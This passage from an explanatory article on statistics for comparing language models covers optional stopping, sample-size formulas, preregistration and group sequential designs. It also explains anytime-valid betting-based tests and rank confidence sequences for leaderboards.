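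The rule also relies on the team setting and recording its target width in advance. Otherwise, the team could stop because A was ahead and then claim that the width it had reached was its target.

### What survives optional stopping

| What the team relies on | With optional stopping | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior or Bayes factor for the data it has | Unchanged | The prior doesn't depend on the stopping plan |
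| The share of its claims that are true | At least as high as the stated probabilities imply | The true gaps follow the prior |
| The false-positive rate for equal models | Rises as fast as with p-values | The prior is flat |
| The estimated gap after an early stop | Exaggerated | The prior is flat or very wide |

A realistic prior reduces the exaggeration. In the earlier two-look example, A's true lead was one point, and teams that stopped after 1,000 items with A significantly ahead reported an average lead of 2.6 points. With a prior standard deviation of one point, the average posterior estimate for those teams is about 1.2 points.

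Repeated looks increase the share of false claims even if the prior is exactly right. When a team tests once at a threshold of 97.5%, the posterior probability that its claim is true will often be well above the threshold, so fewer than 2.5% of its claims are false. A team that looks continuously stops as soon as the probability passes 97.5%, so about 2.5% of its claims are false. Massonnaud and colleagues found this increase in simulated clinical trials.

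They also found that when the reader's prior differs from the team's, the reader's confidence in a positive result depends on both priors, and the disagreement matters more as the number of looks at the data grows. A team can design its evaluation to limit the false-positive rate, but it can't guarantee every reader the same share of true claims, because readers have different priors.

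## How can runs and looks be planned in advance?

A team can keep its false-positive rate at 5% by choosing the number of items before it starts, testing once when it has them all, and stopping there whatever the result. The number of items it needs depends on the smallest gap it wants to detect.

### One planned test

With N items, the gap between two models has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. A two-sided test at 5% calls the gap significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push about half of all evaluations below the cut-off. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Writing δ for the true gap and solving for N gives

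N = 2.8² × σ² / δ² = 7.84 × σ² / δ²

For small gaps, σ² is close to the share of discordant items. If that share is 10%, detecting a one-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 7,840 items, and detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,960.

| Smallest gap to detect | Items needed, 5% discordant | Items needed, 10% discordant | Items needed, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,680 | 31,360 | 62,720 |
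| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |

Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of models from a public leaderboard by drawing 1,000 samples of the prescribed size from their recorded answers. The gap was significant under McNemar's test in 80% to 83% of the samples.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest gap that an existing benchmark can detect, 2.8σ/√N. If 10% of items are discordant, this gap is about 0.75 points on MMLU (14,042 questions) and about 7 points on HumanEval (164 problems). *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses the rearranged formula to judge how many seeds its models should play against each opponent.

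Collecting several answers per item reduces the smallest detectable gap by lowering σ². In the earlier example, with a between-item variance of 0.08 and a within-item variance of 0.04, the smallest detectable gap is 4.3 points for 500 items with one answer each. Ten answers per item lower it to 3.6 points, and further reruns cannot lower it below 3.5.

The team can estimate the share of discordant items from a small pilot or from published results for similar models. For δ, it should use the smallest gap that would change its decision, not the gap from the pilot, because a gap measured on a few hundred items is mostly noise. Kotawala points out that putting the observed gap into the formula only restates the p-value. The HellaSwag comparison of gemma and Llama, with a p-value of 0.049, had about half the items the formula requires for the observed gap, as does any comparison that only just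 reaches 0.05.

Kotawala also warns against calculating a sample size for unpaired comparisons and then shrinking it to allow for pairing. If the calculator uses the variance of one model's score instead of the variance of the difference between two models' scores, the result is half of what the team needs. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' answers, this shortcut gives 515 items, but the team needs 1,028.

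Testing many pairs of models requires more items per pair. A team that tests 40 pairs and divides alpha by 40 needs 2.1 times as many items for each pair as it would to test only one.

### How many training runs?

A team comparing two training methods can use the same formula, with N as the number of seeds and σ as the standard deviation of the difference between the methods on the same seed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating σ from a pilot of about ten seeds.

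Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that each method needs 29 runs. They asked how often one run of method A would beat one run of method B, and set 75% as the smallest rate worth detecting because it separated published improvements from noise in their five test cases. With a one-sided alpha of 5% and 95% power, a standard formula then gives 29 runs. It gives 17 runs if power is lowered to 80%, and 181 runs at 95% power if A wins only 60% of the time. The figure of 29 therefore depends on these choices and is not a general minimum.

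Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing the runs by giving both methods the same data split and, where it makes sense, the same seeds. As with pairing by item, this cancels the variation that the two methods share.

The number of runs needed also depends on the claim being tested. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find objects in a small grid world and separated the variation between seeds from the randomness of the evaluation. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a ten-point gap in the final success rate. Many researchers instead use a yes-or-no measure of whether each agent "acquired" the task. This would take about a hundred seeds, because 76% of the variation in that measure came from evaluation noise.

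Showing that two methods perform equally well is harder, since a non-significant difference between a few runs proves very little. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) require the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside a margin the team chose beforehand. They re-examined a study that had trained two methods twice each. The methods' AUROC scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how well a model separates two classes, were within 0.006 of each other.

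With a margin of 0.01, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Reaching an 80% chance would take twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical. But the estimate of twelve uses a standard deviation estimated from four runs, and the 95% range for the number of runs needed is 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with an upper confidence limit for the pilot's variance, and never using fewer than five runs per method.

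### What preregistration fixes

*Preregistration* means recording the plan, with a date that others can verify, before seeing any results. The p-value then refers to a sampling distribution that the team can't adjust afterwards. For a benchmark comparison, the plan would settle at least these choices:

| Choice | What the plan might state | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, prompts and temperature | Trying several variants and reporting the best |
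| Items | The 1,960 items, or the random draw that picks them | Keeping the subjects where one model does well |
| Runs | One answer per item, or ten listed training seeds | Adding or dropping seeds after a disappointing result |
| Failures | How timeouts and unreadable answers count | Excluding the awkward cases |
| Test | Exact McNemar test, two-sided, alpha of 0.05 | Choosing between p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 |
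| Smallest gap that matters | One point | Presenting a tiny significant gap as important |
| Looks | After every 400 items, with a threshold for each | Stopping at a lucky moment |
| Comparisons | All pairs that count towards the correction | Reporting one success out of ten attempts |

Reveron-Fonseca shows how software can enforce such a plan. Before any run started, a file fixed the agents, the training budget and the rule for generating seeds. The software stored a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the text, and refused to continue an experiment whose plan had changed. When a run failed, the experimenter had to repeat it with the same seed.

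The final comparison used 64 maps that no agent had seen. Reveron-Fonseca opened them only once, after committing the analysis. The plan required an agent with memory to score at least 15 points higher than an equally large agent that had a clock but no memory. The agent without memory came within 3.3 points, so most of the 25-point lead that had prompted the study came from knowing the time. The correction for multiple tests still counted one planned comparison that was never run. Reveron-Fonseca added another agent after looking at 46 of 80 runs, and reported its results as exploratory, with no verdict.

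Preregistering a plan doesn't by itself lower the false-positive rate. A team that preregisters five looks at an alpha of 0.05 each still has a false-positive rate of 14.2%. Preregistration is also easier to evade with benchmarks than in medicine, because a team can run a public benchmark overnight and write the plan the next morning. Protection is better when someone else holds unpublished test items until the plan is final.

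### Five planned looks

Collecting 1,960 items is wasteful if the true gap is five points. A *group sequential design* lets a team stop early by setting stricter thresholds for a planned series of looks, so that the false-positive rate over all of them is 5%. Medical researchers often use such designs. For example, the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine planned five looks.

Suppose the team collects up to 2,000 items in random order and looks after every 400. Pocock proposed in 1977 using the same threshold at every look, which for five looks is a p-value of about 0.016. Dividing 0.05 by five gives 0.01, which is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 a threshold that starts very strict and relaxes with each look. Their cut-off for z at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k).

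| Items so far | Pocock: z | Pocock: gap needed, in points | O'Brien–Fleming: z | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value | O'Brien–Fleming: gap needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.41 | 3.8 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 7.2 |
| 800 | 2.41 | 2.7 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 3.6 |
| 1,200 | 2.41 | 2.2 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| 1,600 | 2.41 | 1.9 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.41 | 1.7 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 1.4 |

The gaps assume that 10% of items are discordant. O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires the same lead in correct answers at every look, about 29. Pocock's rule requires a lead of about 15 at the first look and 34 at the last.

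If model A is really five points better, Pocock's rule ends the evaluation after 400 items more than three quarters of the time. O'Brien and Fleming's rule stops there less than a tenth of the time, but it usually ends the evaluation at the second look. The drawback of Pocock's rule is that a team that reaches 2,000 items with a p-value of 0.03 can't call the result significant, although a team that had planned a single test could.

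For a true gap of two points, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Power with at most 2,000 items | Average number of items used | Maximum needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 81% | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 80% | 1,590 | 2,015 |
| Five looks, Pocock | 72% | 1,400 | 2,410 |

With O'Brien and Fleming's looks, the maximum sample size is barely larger than a single test's, and the average is about a fifth smaller. Pocock's rule raises the maximum by 23%, which is a problem if the benchmark has only 2,000 items but matters less if the team can generate more. *Sequential Analysis* gives similar figures for a study of people with two looks and 90% power. A single test needs 172 participants. A Pocock-type design needs up to 190 but averages about 132, and an O'Brien–Fleming-type design needs up to 172 and averages about 149.

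None of these designs saves much if the models are equally good, since at least 95% of such evaluations continue to the last item. A team that often compares near-identical models should also plan a futility rule, such as stopping if A is behind after 800 items. If the team lowers its other thresholds to account for the comparisons it abandons, it must follow the futility rule every time. *Sequential Analysis* recommends leaving those thresholds unchanged, so that the team can continue past the futility limit without raising its false-positive rate.

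### When the looks don't happen on schedule

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's rules assume a fixed number of looks at fixed points. Evaluations seldom run so neatly, because a model provider may go offline or a batch may finish late. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with *alpha spending*. The team fixes in advance a function that gives the total false-positive rate it may have used up by the time it has collected a share t of its planned items. A function that behaves much like Pocock's rule is

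alpha spent by t = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

where e is 2.718. It rises from 0 at the start to 0.05 when t is 1.

Suppose the first look is planned after 400 of 2,000 items, when t is 0.2. The function allows 0.0148, which becomes the p-value threshold. If the look happens at 500 items instead, t is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.0179. If the second look then comes at 800 items, the function allows 0.0262 in total, so that look may add 0.0083. Software finds the threshold that adds this amount, accounting for the data the two looks share.

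Alpha spending also helps a team that collects slightly more data than planned. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, researchers planned 198 observations but collected 206. They had spent 0.0382 of their alpha on two earlier looks, which left 0.0118 for the final one. Recalculating the threshold for the larger sample lowered it only from 0.0216 to 0.0208.

This works only if the reason for moving a look is unrelated to the results. A team that looks early because A has just pulled ahead, or collects 8 more observations because the p-value is 0.03, can still have a false positive rate above 5%.

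### AdaStop for training seeds

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, each new seed can require days of training. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) examined 18 papers that used the MuJoCo simulated robotics tasks, all from a leading 2022 conference. Eleven compared agents on only three to five runs, and three used more than ten.

AdaStop trains every agent on a batch of seeds, compares their scores, and trains another batch if the result is unclear, up to a planned maximum. At each look it runs a *permutation test*, which shuffles the scores between the agents many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, and often they aren't. Each look may use an equal share of alpha. The method also corrects for comparing more than two agents.

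Suppose a team uses AdaStop to compare two agents, with six planned looks and five scores per agent at the first look. Ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, ignoring which group is which. The significance threshold at the first look is 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, which leaves room for only one of the 126 splits (1/126 is about 0.0079). AdaStop can therefore stop at the first look only if every score of one agent beats every score of the other.

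Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on published scores of two agents, SAC and TD3, on a simulated running task. With up to five batches of four seeds, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time. It used about 12 scores per agent on average, while a fixed-size t-test needs 15 for 80% power, but it sometimes used as many as 20.

They then compared four agents on five MuJoCo tasks, with up to 30 seeds each. On one task, five seeds were enough to separate SAC from all the others. The comparisons that used all 30 seeds were those in which AdaStop found no difference. On another task, AdaStop settled every comparison after ten seeds by using a shortcut for accepting equality early, but the shortcut has weaker theoretical support.

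AdaStop guarantees its error rate for the hypothesis that two agents have identical score distributions. Teams usually care about average scores, for which the guarantee holds only approximately. In simulations where the averages were equal but the distributions differed, the false-positive rate reached about 10% in one case and 20% in another. Mathieu and colleagues recommend planning for at least 30 seeds per agent in total, although most comparisons will stop earlier. The method also handles only one task at a time, so it can't show that an agent is better across a collection of tasks.

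### Early stopping on a leaderboard

Arviv and colleagues applied group sequential testing to the recorded answers of 206 vision-language models on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples from six datasets. They started with 600 examples, added 100 at a time and used a Pocock-type spending function.

To estimate one model's score to within ±2.5 points, evaluation could stop after about 20% of the examples. It took about 30% to reach ±2 points and about half to reach ±1.5 points. More examples beyond that helped little, because the leaderboard weights every dataset equally and the smallest datasets limit the precision of the average.

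Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. If the models were more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. Letting the evaluation stop once two models were clearly within 2 points saved many of those examples too.

The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. But the sequential method could use up to 14,400 examples, so this result is mainly an argument against choosing a small sample by guesswork.

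These results hold only if the team fixes the number of looks beforehand, so it can't add one because a comparison is close. Arviv and colleagues also left out any correction for testing many pairs, to keep the study simple. Five models make ten pairs, and dividing alpha by ten would require about 70% more items per pair in a single planned test. The savings for a full ranking would therefore be smaller than for one pair.

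### After an unplanned look or extra runs

If a team departs from its plan, the corrections it can make depend on when it departed. The analysis needs no correction if the team added items for a reason unrelated to the results, by Anscombe's argument about random sample sizes.

If the team looked at the results before the planned end, it can still change the sample size with a *combination test*. Suppose the team planned one test after 2,000 items, but after 1,000 it finds a z of 1.5 in favour of A and wants to collect 3,000 more items instead of 1,000. Under the original plan, the final result would be significant only if the z from the next 1,000 items alone was at least 1.96 × √2 − 1.5 = 1.27. If the models are equally good, the probability of that is 10%. The team can replace those 1,000 items with any number of new ones, as long as it calculates z from the new items alone and keeps the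 cut-off of 1.27.

The chance of a false positive from that point on is still 10%, as the original plan allowed, so the overall rate stays at 5%. If A's true lead is one point and 10% of items are discordant, the larger second batch raises the chance of success from 39% to 68%. But the 3,000 new items together count only as much as the first 1,000. The correction also assumes that the team would not have stopped and announced a winner at the unplanned look.

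Items added after the planned test has missed significance are harder to correct for. Suppose a team gets a p-value of 0.08 on its planned 1,000 items, adds 1,000 more, and gets 0.04 on all 2,000. If the team would have reported a p-value below 0.05 on the first 1,000, its procedure has the 8.3% false-positive rate of two uncorrected looks, and no later calculation can bring that down to 5%.

The team can still report a corrected p-value that accounts for the possible early stop. This is 0.065 if the team ranks results by z alone, and 0.075 if it ranks significant results from the first batch as the most extreme. The report should also give the original 0.08, the uncorrected 0.04, the two sample sizes and the rule the team thinks it followed.

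A cleaner option is to treat the first 2,000 items as a pilot and run one planned test on new ones. The test's p-value is valid whatever happened before, as long as the team reports it whether or not it is significant. The team can estimate the share of discordant items from the pilot and use it in the sample-size formula to calculate how many new items the test needs. If the benchmark has no unused items, the team has to write or find some.

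Some departures from the plan cannot be corrected for. If the team kept only the best of an unknown number of variants, nobody can calculate a valid p-value. If it looked at the results often but kept no record of the looks, a reader can only use Robbins's formula to set an upper limit on the false positive rate. For a one-sided test at 5%, that limit is 42% when the sample could have grown tenfold.

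## Which tests stay valid however often one looks?

A group sequential design needs a maximum sample size, and its guarantee fails if the team keeps collecting data past that maximum. A team that can't name a maximum can instead measure the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

Suppose models A and B answer items in random order. The gambler starts with a fund of 1 and, before each discordant item (one that only one model answers correctly), stakes part of the fund on A at even odds. With a stake of one half, the fund grows by 50% if A is correct and shrinks by 50% if B is. The gambler can't borrow, so the fund never falls below zero.

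If the models are equally accurate, each discordant item is a fair coin toss, so the fund's expected value after the next item equals its present value, whatever the stake. A large fund is therefore evidence that the models are not equally accurate.

At a score of 9–3, the fund is 1.5<sup>9</sup> × 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 4.8. The value is the same whether the team planned to stop after 12 disagreements or at B's third win, although the p-value was 0.073 for the first plan and 0.033 for the second.

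### Why the fund seldom reaches 20

*Ville's inequality* says that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the fund ever reaches a value c is at most 1/c. For a fund of 20, that is 5%. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the fund reaches 20 and keeps the money.
2. Every bet is fair, and so is not betting. Over many imagined repetitions, the average fund is therefore still 1 after any number of items.
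3. Let q be the share of repetitions in which the fund has reached 20 by then. Those repetitions contribute at least 20q to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%.
4. The argument works for any number of items, so the limit also holds if the evaluation never ends.

The third step fails if the fund can go negative, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be certain to come out ahead eventually.

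A team that declares A better when the fund reaches 20 can look after every item, stop whenever it likes and continue after a disappointing result, and its false-positive rate will stay at or below 5%. This also holds if A is worse than B, since bets on A then lose money on average. A team that waits for z to pass 1.96 has no such limit, because z is certain to pass 1.96 eventually, even if the models are equally good.

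The 5% limit is not very loose. Khosravi and Huo tested their method for ranking models with such funds by simulating four equally accurate models over 400 items. With the error limit set at 20%, the method wrongly ruled out the true ranking in 18.4% of 4,000 runs.

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value when one stops is at most one, whatever the stopping rule. A test is *anytime-valid* if its error guarantee holds under any stopping rule, however often one looks at the data.

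*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. Ville treated a gambler's capital as a test of a probability theory. If the gambler makes a lot of money betting at the odds the theory gives, that casts doubt on the theory. Statisticians adopted his mathematics but were slow to treat the capital itself as a measure of evidence.

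### Wald's test and the size of the stake

The stake doesn't affect the false-positive rate, but it does affect how quickly the fund grows when A really is better. If A wins a share θ of the discordant items, the best long-run stake is a fraction 2θ − 1 of the fund. With a true lead of one point and 10% of items discordant, A wins 55% of the discordant items, so the gambler should stake 10%. If the gambler staked half the fund on every item instead, the typical fund would be about 0.0001 after 100 discordant items, even though A is the better model.

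Betting a fraction 2θ − 1 of the fund on A multiplies the fund by 2θ when A wins and by 2(1 − θ) when B wins. These are the likelihood ratios of θ against a fair coin, so the fund equals the likelihood ratio for all the data so far. Abraham Wald based his *sequential probability ratio test* on this ratio in the 1940s. The tester names a specific alternative, updates the ratio after every observation, and stops when it is large enough to reject the null hypothesis or small enough to accept it.

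Suppose a team tests for the alternative that A wins 60% of discordant items, with a one-sided false-positive rate of 5% and 80% power. Under Wald's formulas, the team declares A better when the fund reaches 16 and gives up when it falls to 0.21. The upper limit can be below 20 because the team abandons some evaluations that would later have crossed it. The test needs about 100 discordant items on average if A does win 60%, and about 70 if the models are equal. A test with a fixed sample needs about 150 in either case.

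In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, under either hypothesis. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) build their method on this result in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*.

However, the saving depends on guessing the alternative correctly. If A wins only 52% of discordant items, a stake of 20% is more than twice the best stake, and the fund tends to shrink.

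### A mixture of bets

A team that doesn't know the gap can split the starting fund among many gamblers, each betting on a different value of θ, and add up their money. The total is still a fund that can't grow on average under the null hypothesis. If the gamblers cover all values of θ from 0 to 1 evenly, the total after A has won w of n discordant items is

fund = 2<sup>n</sup> / ((n + 1) × C(n, w))

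where C(n, w) is the number of ways to place w wins among n items. Gamblers with a θ below one half bet on B, so this fund tests for a difference in either direction.

If A wins 65 of 100 discordant items, the fund is about 11.5, below the threshold of 20. A two-sided test planned for exactly 100 discordant items would give a p-value of 0.0035 for the same result. If A wins 70 of 100, the fund is about 427.

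With the fund at 11.5, the team can collect another 100 discordant items, even if it hadn't planned to. If A wins 60 of them, the fund rises to 47 and the team can declare A better. If A wins only 50, the fund falls to 0.8.

The mixture needs a larger lead than a single planned test:

| Discordant items | Wins A needs, one planned test | Wins A needs for a fund of 20 | Lead needed if 10% of items are discordant, in points |
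|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 66 | 2.2 for the planned test, 3.2 for the fund |
| 1,000 | 532 | 556 | 0.64 and 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 5,193 | 0.20 and 0.39 |

The fund's value is also a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under a uniform prior for θ divided by their probability under a fair coin. Any Bayes factor against a single null value is the value of such a fund, provided its prior doesn't depend on the stopping plan. When the models are equal, the Bayes factor against exact equality therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, which explains why Sanborn and Hills rarely found false evidence against equality.

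Not every Bayesian calculation has this guarantee. If the null hypothesis covers a range of gaps, such as a region of practical equivalence, the Bayes factor has the guarantee only on average over the prior for that range. A posterior probability calculated from a flat prior doesn't have it, because that probability is not the balance of a fund that bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

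### P-values and intervals for every look

One divided by the largest fund so far is an *anytime-valid p-value*. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this p-value ever falls to 0.05 or below is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. For 65 wins in 100, it is 1/11.5 = 0.087 if the fund was never larger before. For 70 wins, it is at most 0.0023.

The largest value a fund has reached exaggerates the evidence. If a fund peaks at 100 and falls back to 2, its anytime-valid p-value is still 0.01, although the data as a whole now hardly favour A. Shafer and colleagues show that the exaggeration is limited and that simple formulas remove it. One formula takes half the square root of the peak, which is 5 here. Some betting strategy ends up with at least that much, however far the original fund falls.

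The same betting method also gives intervals for θ. For each possible value of θ, a separate set of gamblers bets against that value at the odds it implies. At each look, the interval contains the values whose funds have not yet reached 20. The probability that the fund against the true value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95%. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a *confidence sequence*.

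After A wins 65 of 100 discordant items, the confidence sequence gives a range of 49% to 79% for A's true share of these items. The ordinary 95% interval for a planned sample of 100 runs from 55% to 74%. If a team stops early, the wider interval guards against missing the true share, but the estimate in the middle is still exaggerated.

### Ranking a whole leaderboard

A leaderboard makes many comparisons, and the scores are related because all the models answer the same items. Khosravi and Huo developed *rank confidence sequences* for this situation. After each item, the method gives every model a set of possible ranks. With probability at least 95%, every set contains its model's true rank at every look.

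The method first sets up a fund for every ordered pair of models, so that "A beats B" and "B beats A" have separate funds. Each fund is the average wealth of five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of their money, respectively, on every item. In simulations with six models whose accuracies ranged from 50% to 60%, this mixture established 14 of the 15 true differences after 20,000 items, while a single stake of 25% established only 7.

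The second step uses the funds to rule out whole orderings of the models. Three models have 13 possible orderings, including those with ties. Under each ordering, some comparisons are false. If the true ordering is B first, A second and C third, then it is false that A beats B, that C beats A and that C beats B. In that case, the average of the funds for these three bets is itself a fund. The method permanently rules out an ordering when this average reaches 20.

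Only one ordering is true, so the chance of ever eliminating the true one is at most 5%. The method reports whatever all the remaining orderings agree on, so everything it reports is correct as long as the true ordering is among them.

Suppose the fund for "A beats B" has reached 90. Before the method can report that A is better than B, it must reject the eight of the 13 orderings that place B level with A or above it. Seven of them contradict three or four comparisons each, so 90 is enough to bring the average fund for those comparisons above 20. The eighth has all three models tied and contradicts all six comparisons, so the six funds must add up to 120. If the fund for "A beats C" stands at 40, the total passes 120 and the method reports that A beats B. If the other five funds were empty, the fund for "A beats B" would have to reach 120 by itself.

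Checking every ordering is practical for up to about eight models, which have 545,835 orderings. For longer lists, Khosravi and Huo use integer programming or a shortcut that may establish slightly fewer differences. With 395 models, a single fund must reach 3,112,600 if the other funds contribute nothing. Because funds grow by multiplication, this takes only about five times as many items as reaching 20.

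### As the benchmark runs out

When a benchmark has a fixed number of items, each scored item leaves fewer that could change the outcome. Suppose A leads B by 20 correct answers after 900 of 1,000 items. If A is not better on the whole benchmark, B must outscore A by at least 20 on the last 100 items, an average of 0.2 per item. To keep the odds fair, the method therefore raises the payout for bets on A.

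At these odds, even a tie on the next item counts as evidence for A, because B needed to gain ground and didn't. The boldest gambler's fund grows by 12.5% after one tie and 14-fold if the models tie on the next 20 items.

With this adjustment, the result concerns only the ranking on the complete benchmark, which is known exactly once the last item has been scored. A team that wants to know which model would do better on new items of the same kind has to use the ordinary odds, without the adjustment.

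### Results for 395 models

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to the recorded answers of 395 language models from a public leaderboard. They revealed the items of each of six benchmarks in 50 random orders and updated the report after every 1% of the items. In a second analysis, they stopped testing a model as soon as the method had established whether it was in the top three. The method allows a team to drop a model at any time, for any reason based on the scores so far.

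| Benchmark | Items | True differences established halfway | True differences established at the end | Share of the full evaluation needed for top-three status | Models whose status was settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 86% | 99.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 77% | 99.2% | 15.2% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 78% | 98.9% | 16.7% | 99.2% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 26% | 95.5% | 47.3% | 99.5% |
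| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 48% | 97.0% | 36.9% | 99.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 55% | 97.0% | 27.3% | 97.7% |

None of these runs produced a false report. The 6.2% figure for MMLU is an average of about 870 questions per model. Most of the 395 models were far from third place and dropped out early.

The saving is proportionally smaller for a team that cares only about strong models. Deciding whether each of the 20 highest-scoring models ranked in the top three took 31% of their MMLU evaluation. That is still only a quarter as many answers in total as the 395 models needed, but Khosravi and Huo needed the complete results to know which 20 models to include.

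Strong models are also harder to separate. Among the top 20 models, the method established 50% of the true differences using half of MMLU, but practically none using half of ARC-Challenge. In 900 runs on smaller groups of models, it made one false report.

### What the freedom to look costs

Kotawala estimated that on MMLU-Pro, an anytime-valid test of one pair of models needs 2.15 times as many items as a single planned test with the same power. A design with five scheduled looks can need only 3% more items than the single test, so a team that knows when it will look can use far fewer items than an anytime-valid test requires.

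Kotawala then checked whether the benchmark was large enough to detect gaps of the observed size with 80% power. Of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten, it was too small for four with a single planned test and for five with an anytime-valid test. On another leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons had too little data with a single planned test, and 14 did with an anytime-valid test.

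Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, the additional MMLU-Pro pair, were 1.9 points apart. A planned test needs 5,787 questions to detect this gap, and 2.15 times that is about 12,440, slightly more than the benchmark's 12,032. Kotawala writes that the recorded answers fail to cross the anytime-valid threshold, but this doesn't follow from the sample-size calculation and appears to be wrong. Reflection-70B won 1,680 of the discordant items and Arcee-Blitz won 1,454. With these counts, the uniform mixture gives a fund of about 78, well above the threshold of 20. It would fall short only after a correction for nine pairs, which raises the threshold to 180.

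So the five pairs reflect a benchmark too small to make success likely, rather than a failure of the test. Allowing for questions that cluster by subject matters more than allowing for repeated looks, since it raises the count from four to six with only one look.

Kotawala also simulated two pairs of models with gaps of 2.4 and 7.8 points. The anytime-valid test stopped, on average, after 1.8 to 2.3 times the sample size of a planned test. Its false-positive rates were 3.5% and 4.3%.

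Khosravi and Huo found a smaller loss of power on whole leaderboards. After a quarter of a benchmark, methods designed for a single planned look detected up to 8 percentage points more of the true differences among the top 20 models than their own method did. Halfway through, their method matched or beat the best of these on five of six benchmarks and trailed it by 4 points on TruthfulQA.

Part of the difference arises because Kotawala asks how the models compare on an endless supply of questions, while Khosravi and Huo rank them on a finite benchmark and benefit from the adjusted odds. Also, every method that compares 20 models at once needs strict thresholds, so the extra strictness for repeated looks matters less.

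Ling and colleagues point out that testing in stages can take longer, because each batch has to finish before the team can decide whether to start the next. A team that can run a whole benchmark in parallel in an hour may prefer to do that, even if it collects more answers than it needs.

### Other methods and what they assume

Several other methods from 2026 use funds in different settings.

| Method | When the fund changes | What the result covers | What it relies on |
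|---|---|---|---|
| Kotawala | After each discordant item | Two models on new items of the same kind | Independent items |
| Khosravi and Huo | After each item | All ranks, on the benchmark or on new items | Random item order |
| Gao and colleagues | After each complete run | All pairs, on the benchmark | Independent runs |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | After each human vote | Two models on a chosen set of prompts | Known probability of picking each prompt |

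The random order matters because the bets are fair only if the next item is drawn at random. Suppose A and B do equally well over a whole benchmark, but A is better at the subject that comes first. If A wins the first eight discordant items, a gambler who stakes half the fund on A each time grows it from 1 to 25.6 and wrongly declares A better. Shuffling the items beforehand prevents this, as long as every model answers them in the same order.

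Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by updating their funds only after complete runs. They set each stake in proportion to the item's share of the benchmark, so A's advantage on some items cancels B's on others. In their simulations, betting item by item led to false claims when the models had different strengths or when answers within a dialogue affected each other.

They found the same weakness on real data by splitting 20 runs of one model into two groups of 10 and treating the groups as different models. The item-by-item method wrongly rated one group better more often than their own method did. On GSM8K, their method ranked 41 of 45 pairs of models after two complete runs, while the best competing method with the same guarantee needed six.

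They can also require a minimum margin. With a one-point margin, the method no longer ranks Granite-4.1-8B above Phi-4 on GSM8K, because they differ by 0.7 points.

The basic fund is no longer valid if items are picked according to earlier results, because they are then not a fair sample. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this. For example, if their method is twice as likely to pick a prompt as its share of the target set implies, it halves the fund before paying out the bet. They can therefore concentrate on prompts that are likely to separate two models, and they produced accurate rankings with 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) also studies how to identify the best models with selected questions.

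Khosravi and Huo don't allow this kind of selection. Their method also doesn't cover votes between pairs of answers, because voters may usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no true ordering.

The list of models has to be final before the evaluation starts. Adding a model halfway through creates more comparisons in every ordering and changes the averages that determine which orderings remain. A leaderboard that expects new models would have to reserve part of its 5% for them from the start. Providers also must not update the models during the evaluation.

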